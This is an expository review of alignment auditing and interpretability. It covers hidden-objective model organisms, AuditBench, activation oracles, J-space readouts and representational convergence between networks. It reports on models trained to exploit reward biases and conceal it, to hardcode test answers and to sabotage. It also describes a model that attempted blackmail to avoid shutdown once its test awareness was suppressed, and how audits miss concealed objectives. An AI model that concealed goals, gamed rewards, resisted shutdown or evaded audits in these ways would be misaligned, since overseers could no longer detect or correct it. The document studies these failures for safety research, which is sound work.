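*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes how the objective got into the model. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It then used example answers, followed by reinforcement learning, to train the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. If the model also exploits the other five, it has learned the general aim of getting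 high scores, not just a list of habits.

The game was meant to compare black-box access, where auditors can only send text to the model and read its output, with white-box access, where they can also examine its internals. Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*, a later benchmark for audits.

One of the white-box tools was a sparse autoencoder. An activation h mixes many concepts in one list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder turns it into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from f. In a common version,

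f = ReLU(Wh + b)  and  ĥ = Df + c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. Each entry of f is called a feature. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and naming it.

Unlike a probe, an autoencoder doesn't need labels, so it can turn up a concept that the auditors hadn't thought of. That makes it useful for finding problems. It is much less useful for certifying their absence, because the reconstruction isn't exact and people can't declare a feature harmless if they don't know what it represents. (The next section discusses whether different autoencoders even find the same features.)

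The replication shows how a black-box audit can miss a hidden objective. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, the same objective and trained it not to disclose it. They then tried two techniques from the original game. The first makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, and the second has it complete a passage about why an assistant keeps putting chocolate in recipes. On Anthropic's model, the first had revealed something about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples and the second in 11.4 per cent. Both rates were close to zero on the new model, so an auditor who relied on these techniques would have passed it.

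The researchers also looked at the 20 autoencoder features most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. One was active both when the model read the invented documents and when it exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending films, so the objective had left a trace. But in the original Llama, this feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they admit that they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

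### Auditing agents and their success rates

A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, therefore used language models as auditors. Their investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved Anthropic's game in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. The rate rose to 42 per cent when many copies worked in parallel and another agent combined their findings. Interpretability and searching the training data were key to winning. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so these results may not be representative.

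A second agent builds tests for a behaviour that has already been specified. In 88 per cent of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This comes closer to certifying absence, but only for that one behaviour. A third agent looks for anything concerning by holding hundreds of conversations. It found seven of ten planted behaviours but also produced many transcripts that a person had to review.

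*AuditBench* offers more variety, with 14 hidden behaviours that include flattery, hostility to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. The researchers planted each one in two ways, through documents that describe the behaviour or through conversations that demonstrate it. They also taught concealment in two ways, by training on answers that don't reveal the behaviour or by doing that and also penalising confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

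| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A second model that writes the beginnings of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

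The three best tools are all black-box. The five white-box tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and weren't penalised for confessing. On models penalised for confessing, they lowered the average by three to four points.

On this benchmark, questioning the models worked better than examining their internals, although the internals had been key in Anthropic's game. The advantage of questioning also depends on how the researchers trained the models. Asking a model to continue raw text works best on models that learned their behaviour from raw text. On models that learned from demonstrations and were penalised for confessing, no tool outperformed ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat.

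A trace of a hidden behaviour can help an agent find that behaviour, but the agent still has to form the right hypothesis. In one of the easier models with the bias against AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one run out of 16 using ordinary chat. It found the bias in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance and criticism of governments. Another model cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic questions about code and missed the cheating.

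*AuditBench* measures only whether an agent can find a hidden behaviour, not whether it can tell that a model has none. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent must make ten guesses about any model, even a harmless one.

We can estimate how much a clean result from such an audit is worth. Suppose people give a model a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden objective, and the audit finds such objectives 42 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is

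(0.10 × 0.58) / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90) ≈ 6.1%

With a detection rate of 22 per cent, the average across tools for the hardest group in *AuditBench*, it is about 8 per cent. Both figures assume that real hidden objectives are as easy to find as planted ones. Real ones may be harder to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of what a model represents.

### Translating activations into language

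Interpreting features one by one is slow, so some researchers train a model to do the reading. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the model under audit to answer questions in plain language about activations. The question follows a few placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the audited model to the copy's own early activation h:

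h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The bars stand for length, so the added vector is always as long as h. This discards the length of v, so v and 2v give the oracle the same input. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some ask about the instructions a model received, some are yes-or-no classifications, and others ask for the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

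An activation oracle therefore learns to translate activations into language, and it doesn't need any part of the model to match a human concept. In principle, it could learn to compute M xor N from system B's state and report C. But it only reads activations, and it can learn only the translations that its training examples happen to teach.

Karvonen and colleagues checked the oracle's answers on models with planted secrets. When models hinted at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. For models that followed instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best earlier interpretability method 52 per cent. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret.

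In a real audit, nobody has the correct answers to check the oracle's against. The oracle gets many things wrong, and it often answers even when its confidence is low, because its training doesn't teach it to express uncertainty. When it is right only 21 per cent of the time, its wrong answers may sound just as plausible as its right ones.

The oracle can also give a right answer for the wrong reason, by using the activations to reconstruct the text the model was reading and then answering as any reader of that text would. Researchers call this text inversion. It is a version of the human simulator, since it uses only the record. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists it as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and adds that they hallucinate, give vague answers and can't be verified as faithful.

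One way to exclude text inversion is to ask the oracle about facts that aren't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the tastes of 100 invented people, gave them only "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food and other details. Oracles for the open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time. Auditors could ask the same questions of a language model that sees only the text. If its answers match the oracle's, the oracle's answers are not evidence of hidden knowledge.

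The wording of a question can bias the answer too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to test whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment. Because the oracle may favour whichever word comes last, the researchers ask the question with the two words in both orders and average the results. If the oracle always favours the last word by two units, the bias adds 2 to one result and subtracts 2 from the other, so it cancels in the average. A constant preference for the word "evaluation" wouldn't cancel, and correcting for it would also require a comparison with results for activations from ordinary conversations.

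A stronger test would be to change the part of the activation that seems to carry the fact, then check whether the oracle's answer and the model's behaviour both change as expected. If only the answer changes, the oracle may be reading a copy of the fact that the model doesn't use.

These checks can support an oracle's claim that something is present, but they give much less support to a claim that something is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words, and studies fine-tuned oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle with such a blind spot would report finding nothing wrong in a dangerous model.

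### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations with a fixed formula instead of a trained oracle. They look for directions in a model's activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

A small change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at that position and at all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these effects to a first approximation. They average it over positions and 1,000 texts:

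J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t  (for t′ ≥ t)

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's output layer gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged. Because J_ℓ is averaged over many texts, the scores reflect what the activation tends to make the model output in general, rather than in one particular text.

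The high-scoring words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" scores highly in its middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

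A single edit, swapping "France" for "China", changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked when the edit was twice as strong. When a swap works, the word's direction comes close to being a shared variable, because people can read it, set it, and see several later computations use the new value.

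The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that combine a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25. To test whether reasoning depends on the J-space, they split the representation of an intermediate concept into a part inside it and a remainder. The part inside explained only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when they also held the relevant J-space values fixed.

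This last step is close to the test that certification needs. It holds the readable variables fixed, changes the rest and checks whether the behaviour changes. For these questions, the J-space comes fairly close to mediating the behaviour.

The model does not rely on the J-space for every task. Asked to name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, it names García Márquez, and after a swap from "Spanish" to "French" it names Victor Hugo. But the same swap has no effect when the model is simply continuing the passage, which it does in fluent Spanish. It can also break lines at roughly the right width without any number appearing in the readout, although it must be tracking the length somehow. Suppressing the strongest J-space directions reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero at the heaviest setting, but left judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and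 extracting answers from a text almost unaffected.

Much of the model's computation lies outside the J-space, which never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. The method also covers only concepts with single-token names, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through the J-space, and suggest that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass it.

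The method is still useful for finding problems. Researchers applied it to the model from Anthropic's auditing game and found "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model, and the logit lens missed both. However, the researchers chose these words because they knew the objective. A blind auditor would have had to pick them out from ordinary words like "chat" and "assistant".

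Their blackmail experiment shows a limit of audits that only observe behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut it down that day. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. If the runs were independent, that result would normally rule out a true rate above about 1.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But the readout contained words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these words, along with related directions, the share of runs in which the model stated that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 per cent. The edit may have changed other things as well, and the model still refused in most runs. Even so, the original result applies only to how the model behaves when it can recognise a test.

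### What a developer concludes

Anthropic has also tested its own pre-deployment audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. The paper concludes that the audit would detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

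The word "overtly" matters because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Unlike *AuditBench*, this test includes harmless models, so it can show whether the auditors raise false alarms. But it covers only three saboteurs and two benign models. A method that catches only 37 per cent of such saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in 20, and one that wrongly flags half of all benign models would clear both a quarter of the time. The result is good evidence that the audit can find an obvious problem, but very little evidence about whether it can find a hidden one.

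### Wentworth's guarantee and the case for several layers

Wentworth wants interpretability to guarantee that no important or dangerous cognitive work bypasses the structures people can read. He also wants the tools to keep working when the architecture or the model's own ontology changes, and the structures they find to correspond robustly to things in the world or in mathematics, not merely correlate with human concepts. He warns that someone can understand each of 100 parts separately without understanding the system they form; System B is an example with two parts.

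He thinks natural abstractions could provide the guarantee, because they summarise all the information that is relevant at a distance. On his view, a system would therefore gain no capability by using anything else. If he is right, auditors could concentrate on the natural abstractions. But the theory doesn't specify how a network encodes them, so a network could compute with a natural concept in a form that the auditors' tools don't recognise. The line-breaking example is a mild case, since line length is an ordinary concept.

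A developer can reply that an audit doesn't have to provide the guarantee on its own, because it can be combined with checks on the training data, monitoring after release and limits on what the model is allowed to do. If three checks each miss 40 per cent of problems, together they miss only 6.4 per cent if their failures are independent, but still 40 per cent if they all miss the same problems.

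*AuditBench* shows that different auditing methods can fail on the same models. When the researchers trained models on demonstrations and penalised confessions, neither questioning tools nor interpretability did much better than ordinary chat. When they used documents instead of demonstrations, with the same penalty, the best questioning tool still succeeded 82.6 per cent of the time. For the harder models, a different kind of safeguard may help more than another way of questioning the model or inspecting its internals. For example, a model without access to the company's servers can't sabotage them, whether or not anyone has found its objective.

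Developers can also weaken an audit by training on what it measures. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when somebody interrupted a task to ask for them. Words like "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in its J-space even during uninterrupted tasks. Its behaviour in those tasks improved, and removing the new directions largely undid the improvement. But if training on what a model would say can put "honest" into the readout, other training might do so without making the model more honest.

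## How far trained networks share variables with each other and with us

Auditors who read a network's features hope that these are the network's own variables rather than one of many ways to divide up its activations. We can look for evidence of this by comparing separately trained networks. If they keep learning the same variables, something about the world or training probably favours those variables, and people may have learned them too. Researchers have found a lot of agreement between networks, but mostly in their geometry, meaning which inputs a network represents as similar. Two networks can have the same geometry without sharing any variables.

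### Which things a network represents as similar

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they get larger and train on more data and tasks. It predicts this even when one network is trained only on images and another only on text, because both kinds of data come from the same world. One reason it gives is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few.

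The test of this idea used images from Wikipedia and their captions. Each image was matched with the ten other images that a vision model places closest to it, and each caption with the ten other captions that a language model places closest. The score is the average fraction of image-caption pairs that the two lists have in common. With 1,024 pairs, two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Language models that were better at predicting text also scored higher on similarity to the vision models. But the highest score was 0.16, so fewer than two in ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong or weak agreement.

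The two-bit systems carry exactly the same information but score below chance. In system A, which stores (C, N), each state's two nearest neighbours are the states that differ from it in C alone or in N alone. In system B, which stores (C xor N, N), they are the states that differ in C alone or in both C and N. The systems share one of the two neighbours, so the score is 0.5, while two unrelated systems with four states would average 0.67.

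A third system could store C + N in one slot and C − N in the other. Its four states form the same square as A's, but larger and turned by 45 degrees. It therefore gets a perfect neighbour score against A, although neither slot holds C alone. A high neighbour score is evidence of similar geometry, but not of shared variables.

Later work has also weakened the evidence for shared geometry. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways larger models can score higher by chance. Some measures give unrelated representations a positive score that grows with network width. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which is more likely to be high by chance when the models have more layers.

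To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and repeated the procedure many times. They then counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded what shuffling usually produces. One common measure, centred kernel alignment, compares all pairwise similarities at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. The contrast therefore doesn't necessarily mean that networks converge locally but not globally.

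Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question how local the neighbour score is. Ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of a collection of 1,024, so one car may be another's neighbour only because the collection contains nothing closer. With millions of images, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make.

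For one pair, a vision model and a language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs that work with the same medium, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Even 0.008 is roughly 12,000 times the chance level of 10 in 15 million, so the vision and language models clearly have something in common. (The paper gives about 800 times, which would be right for a collection of one million.) When Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhood at 1 per cent of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

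Longer captions brought the representations of vision and language models closer only up to about 100 to 250 words. When Koepke and colleagues measured ability by reasoning benchmarks, newer language models did not follow the trend that Huh and colleagues had found.

For alignment, the distinctions within a category may matter most, such as the one between a real diamond and a good fake within the category of things that look like diamonds.

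### Translating between models without examples

If two representations have the same geometry, we should be able to find a translator between them without being told which points correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings, where a model represents a whole text as one vector. They collected vectors for a million texts from one model and for a million different texts from another, with nothing in the data linking the two sets.

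Their method trains the translator to produce vectors that a second network, trained to spot fakes, can't distinguish from real ones. It also trains the translator to preserve the similarities between vectors and to return the original when a vector is translated there and back. When the researchers removed any of the method's main components for one pair of models, accuracy fell to about zero.

To test a translation, they ranked 8,192 real vectors in the target space by their closeness to the translated vector. The table below gives cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

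| From | To | Cosine similarity | Correct vector ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | Stella | 0.79 | 98% | 1.1 |
| GTR | GTE | 0.87 | 93% | 2.3 |
| E5 | GTR | 0.74 | 82% | 2.6 |
| Stella | GTE | 0.92 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Granite | CLIP | 0.78 | 35% | 227 |
| GTE | CLIP | 0.62 | 0% | 3,233 |

(The introduction to the paper gives a top similarity of 0.96, but the highest in its tables is 0.92.)

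The ranks are more informative than the cosines. For GTR and GTE, a simpler matching method reached a cosine of 0.85 but never ranked the correct vector first. The perfect result for Stella and GTE is less impressive because both models are built on BERT, an earlier network, and their vectors match without any translation. Results were much worse for CLIP, which also learned from images.

The other results still show that the geometry of one text model can be recovered from another's without any labels, at least with enough data. For GTE and GTR, 50,000 vectors on the GTE side worked almost as well as a million, but 10,000 gave 1 per cent accuracy.

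However, the translations lose some of the finer content. In one test, the researchers compared each medical record's vector with the vectors of many disease descriptions and checked whether any of the ten closest was correct. At least one was correct for 76 to 100 per cent of records when all the vectors came from the same model, but for only 9 to 36 per cent after translation between models built on different networks.

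Translation without paired examples also works only if the shape of each space determines the correspondence. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes this point about alignment without pairs in general. System A's four states form a square, which can be rotated or reflected onto itself in eight ways. All eight translations therefore fit equally well without pairs, much as several maps did in de Blanc's example without the lamp. Real embeddings are much less symmetrical, which is presumably why the method works. But using it between an AI and a person would require a large sample of vectors from the person's world model, which nobody has.

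### Finding the same features twice

Sparse autoencoders, which the audits used, come closer to testing for shared variables because they divide a network's activations into separate features. But they don't reliably find the same features twice, even in the same network.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on one network with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the features of the two autoencoders one-to-one to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if the directions that detect it and the directions that rebuild the activation from it both gave it the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

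By this test, two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42 per cent of their features, of which each had about 32,000. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia 160M, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the nearest available match in the other autoencoder responds to characters inside longer words. An auditor who trained only the second autoencoder would have no feature for those citations.

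The percentages depend on the set-up. Larger autoencoders agreed less, and autoencoders trained for longer agreed more. Earlier studies, which used smaller autoencoders of a different type, found that more than 90 per cent of features recurred in GPT-2. The disagreement shows that the method leaves the choice of features partly to chance. It can't be evidence that networks have different variables, because there was only one network.

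Changing the size of an autoencoder changes its features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that small autoencoders miss features that larger ones find, and that features in larger ones often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. So a larger autoencoder doesn't simply add to a fixed list of basic features.

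The sparsity penalty helps to explain this. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "red" and one for "round". An autoencoder with a feature for each needs two entries of 1, which gives a penalty of 2 (leaving out the factor λ). With a single feature for "red and round", also of length 1, it needs one entry of √2, which gives a lower penalty of about 1.41 for an equally good reconstruction. A large autoencoder has room for "red", "round" and "red and round", so it may use its extra features for combinations. If red and round always occur together, no method based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

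Researchers can train autoencoders to learn more consistent features. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier work by Marks and colleagues, who trained two autoencoders together, pushed them to agree, and got better autoencoders. Training this way makes it less likely that a feature is an accident of the starting weights. But both autoencoders could still agree on a single "red and round" feature when the network uses redness and roundness separately.

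Some evidence of shared units doesn't depend on autoencoders. Huh and colleagues describe "Rosetta Neurons", which are neurons in different vision models that respond to the same patterns. Such neurons are better evidence of shared variables than a neighbour score is, though responding to the same pattern doesn't show that both networks use it in the same way.

### Why data alone cannot fix the variables

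More data wouldn't necessarily make networks settle on the same variables. Suppose the amounts of diamond and gold in a vault, Z₁ and Z₂, vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in suitable units. A network sees only images x = g(Z₁, Z₂). Define two new variables:

U₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2  and  U₂ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2

U₁ and U₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve as Z₁ and Z₂. Since Z₁ = (U₁ + U₂)/√2 and Z₂ = (U₁ − U₂)/√2, a model that stores U₁ and U₂ can produce exactly the same images with the same probabilities. The images therefore can't show which pair is the right one, however many we have.

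The same construction works for other distributions, as long as Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and continuous. We convert each variable to a bell curve by matching percentiles, rotate as before, and convert back. The new variables are again independent and have the original distributions, but each is a mixture of diamond and gold.

Further assumptions can rule out the mixtures. Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and we know that the observations are linear combinations of them. The possible values form a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. The rotated variables U₁ and U₂ are not independent, because U₂ has to be 0 when U₁ is at its maximum. Requiring independence therefore determines the original variables, up to their order, sign and scale. But if the network may also apply non-linear functions, the percentile method makes the mixtures possible again.

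Other methods assume that only a few variables are active at a time. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) attributes this assumption to methods that look for a dictionary of concepts, such as sparse autoencoders. More generally, it says that recent methods for aligning representations implicitly assume that learning recovers the variables that generated the data. The vault example shows that this recovery isn't guaranteed.

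Interventions also help us choose between the models. If someone adds diamonds and changes nothing else, only Z₁ changes in the first model, while both U₁ and U₂ change in the second. We could prefer the model in which each action changes only one variable, but the choice would then depend on the actions. Replacing diamonds with an equal amount of gold changes both Z₁ and Z₂ in the first model but only U₂ in the second. An AI that mostly observed such exchanges might have good reason to store U₂, even if its owners care only about diamonds.

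Training may also lead networks to agree in ways the data don't require. *From Plato to Aristotle* cites a result about deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices. Most of the networks that minimise the ordinary training loss are not aligned with each other, but those favoured by the finite steps of stochastic gradient descent are aligned up to rotation. This may help to explain why trained networks have similar geometry, but it doesn't show that they share variables, since a rotation also turns Z₁ and Z₂ into U₁ and U₂.

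### Models that make nearly the same predictions

Exactly equal predictions can be enough for a linear translator. A language model typically calculates the probability of the next word y from its final state h(x) and a vector w for each word:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = h(x) · (w_y − w_y₀)

Here y₀ is any fixed word. If two models always give the same probabilities, the left-hand side is the same for both. As long as the word vectors differ in enough directions, we can solve these equations for h(x), so the final state of one model is a linear function of the other's.

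Nearly equal predictions guarantee much less. Suppose two models both give one common word a probability of 99.9 per cent and divide the remaining 0.1 per cent between two rare words in a ratio of 73 to 27. A coin flip C determines which rare word gets the larger share in one model, and an independent flip N determines it in the other. When C and N differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions is about 0.00046 nats. They differ half the time, so the average is about 0.00023 nats.

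We can make this divergence as small as we like by making the rare words rarer. But the final state of one model still contains C and nothing about N, and the reverse is true of the other, so the two models don't share even the information. This matters for safety because some of the most important facts have very little effect on predictions. Successful tampering in the vault, for example, leaves the predicted video almost unchanged.

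### How much a translator may do

Whether two systems share variables also depends on which translators we allow. The table applies three rules to the two-bit systems.

| Translator allowed | A and its rotated copy | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the slots | different | different |
| Any linear map | same | different |
| Any invertible map | same | same |

An unrestricted translator can match any network to any algorithm. The proof in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* makes some assumptions about the network, most importantly that different inputs always produce different internal states and that every output can be reached from some state in each layer. Roughly speaking, the translator can then use the state to identify the input, compute what the algorithm would have stored, and choose a new state that leads to the required output. The network only has to preserve enough information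 to identify its input, because the translator does the algorithm's computation.

In one experiment, a language model completes a sentence in which two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Pythia 410M began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Yet a non-linear translator with eight layers matched the algorithm to the network almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. A linear translator came close only once the model had finished training.

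One check is to try the translator on an untrained copy of the network. If it works equally well there, its success on the trained one is not evidence that training produced the variable. Another check is to change the kind of test case. The non-linear translators worked on ordinary test data but failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common.

Researchers can also make the limit on translators too strict. In a smaller network that compares pairs of numbers, linear translators did much worse in the third layer, while non-linear ones still worked. The linear translators may have missed a variable that was there, or the non-linear ones may have constructed it. The paper offers no principled way to tell which happened, so anyone who claims that two systems share a variable should at least specify the translator and report how it performs on an untrained network.

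Model stitching tests a whole layer by connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a learned linear map plus a constant. Huh and colleagues describe a study in which networks trained on different image collections still performed well when stitched together. This shows that one network can use another's state, which a neighbour score can't show, but not that their individual variables match. Koepke and colleagues cite later work in which networks were compatible in their behaviour even though their representations were misaligned.

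### Comparing networks with people

Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't show that they agree with us. Many of them learn from the same internet data with similar architectures, so they could share concepts that people don't have. Huh and colleagues also point out that developers often try to build systems that reason like people. Some of the agreement between networks and people may therefore reflect developers' choices rather than a convergence that other kinds of mind would share.

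The same paper gives some direct evidence of agreement in geometry. It compares how people perceive differences between colours with two learned arrangements, one based on how colour words are used in text and the other on which colours occur together in images. All three are roughly similar. This is good evidence for colour, where people can compare the whole layout, but concepts like honesty have no standard layout to compare with.

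Similar layouts also leave open what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariation can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose part of a network becomes active when the network is shown a horse or a badly lit cow. That part could represent "horse" and be wrong about the cow, or it could represent "horse or badly lit cow" and be right in both cases. Similarly, a variable that tracks the diamond in every training case might represent "diamond or convincing fake". The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to include how a system uses its representations in a task.

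Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026), in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, compared AI systems with people more directly. A model can probably repeat an answer from its training data when asked whether a car is a vehicle, so the researchers also asked about unlikely category members, for example whether an olive is a vehicle, and gave people the same tasks. The models differed from people in some surprising ways. They put "words" in categories like vehicles and clothing, called several vegetables fruit, and counted things from other categories as weapons.

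Some of these answers may be less alien than they look. Botanists call a tomato a fruit and cooks call it a vegetable, so a model that calls a vegetable a fruit may be using a different human concept. A human concept of clothing that includes words is much harder to think of. These errors also occur where people would rarely think to collect labels, so a decoder trained on cars and lorries could look perfect and still be wrong about olives.

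Still, the comparison is between answers, not internal variables. A model might have a variable that matches our concept of a vehicle but fail to use it when asked an odd question, or it might answer as we do without that variable. To find out whether a model has the variable, researchers would have to locate a candidate, record its value for cars, olives and words, and then alter it to see whether the model's answers change as a person's would if they believed the object was a vehicle.
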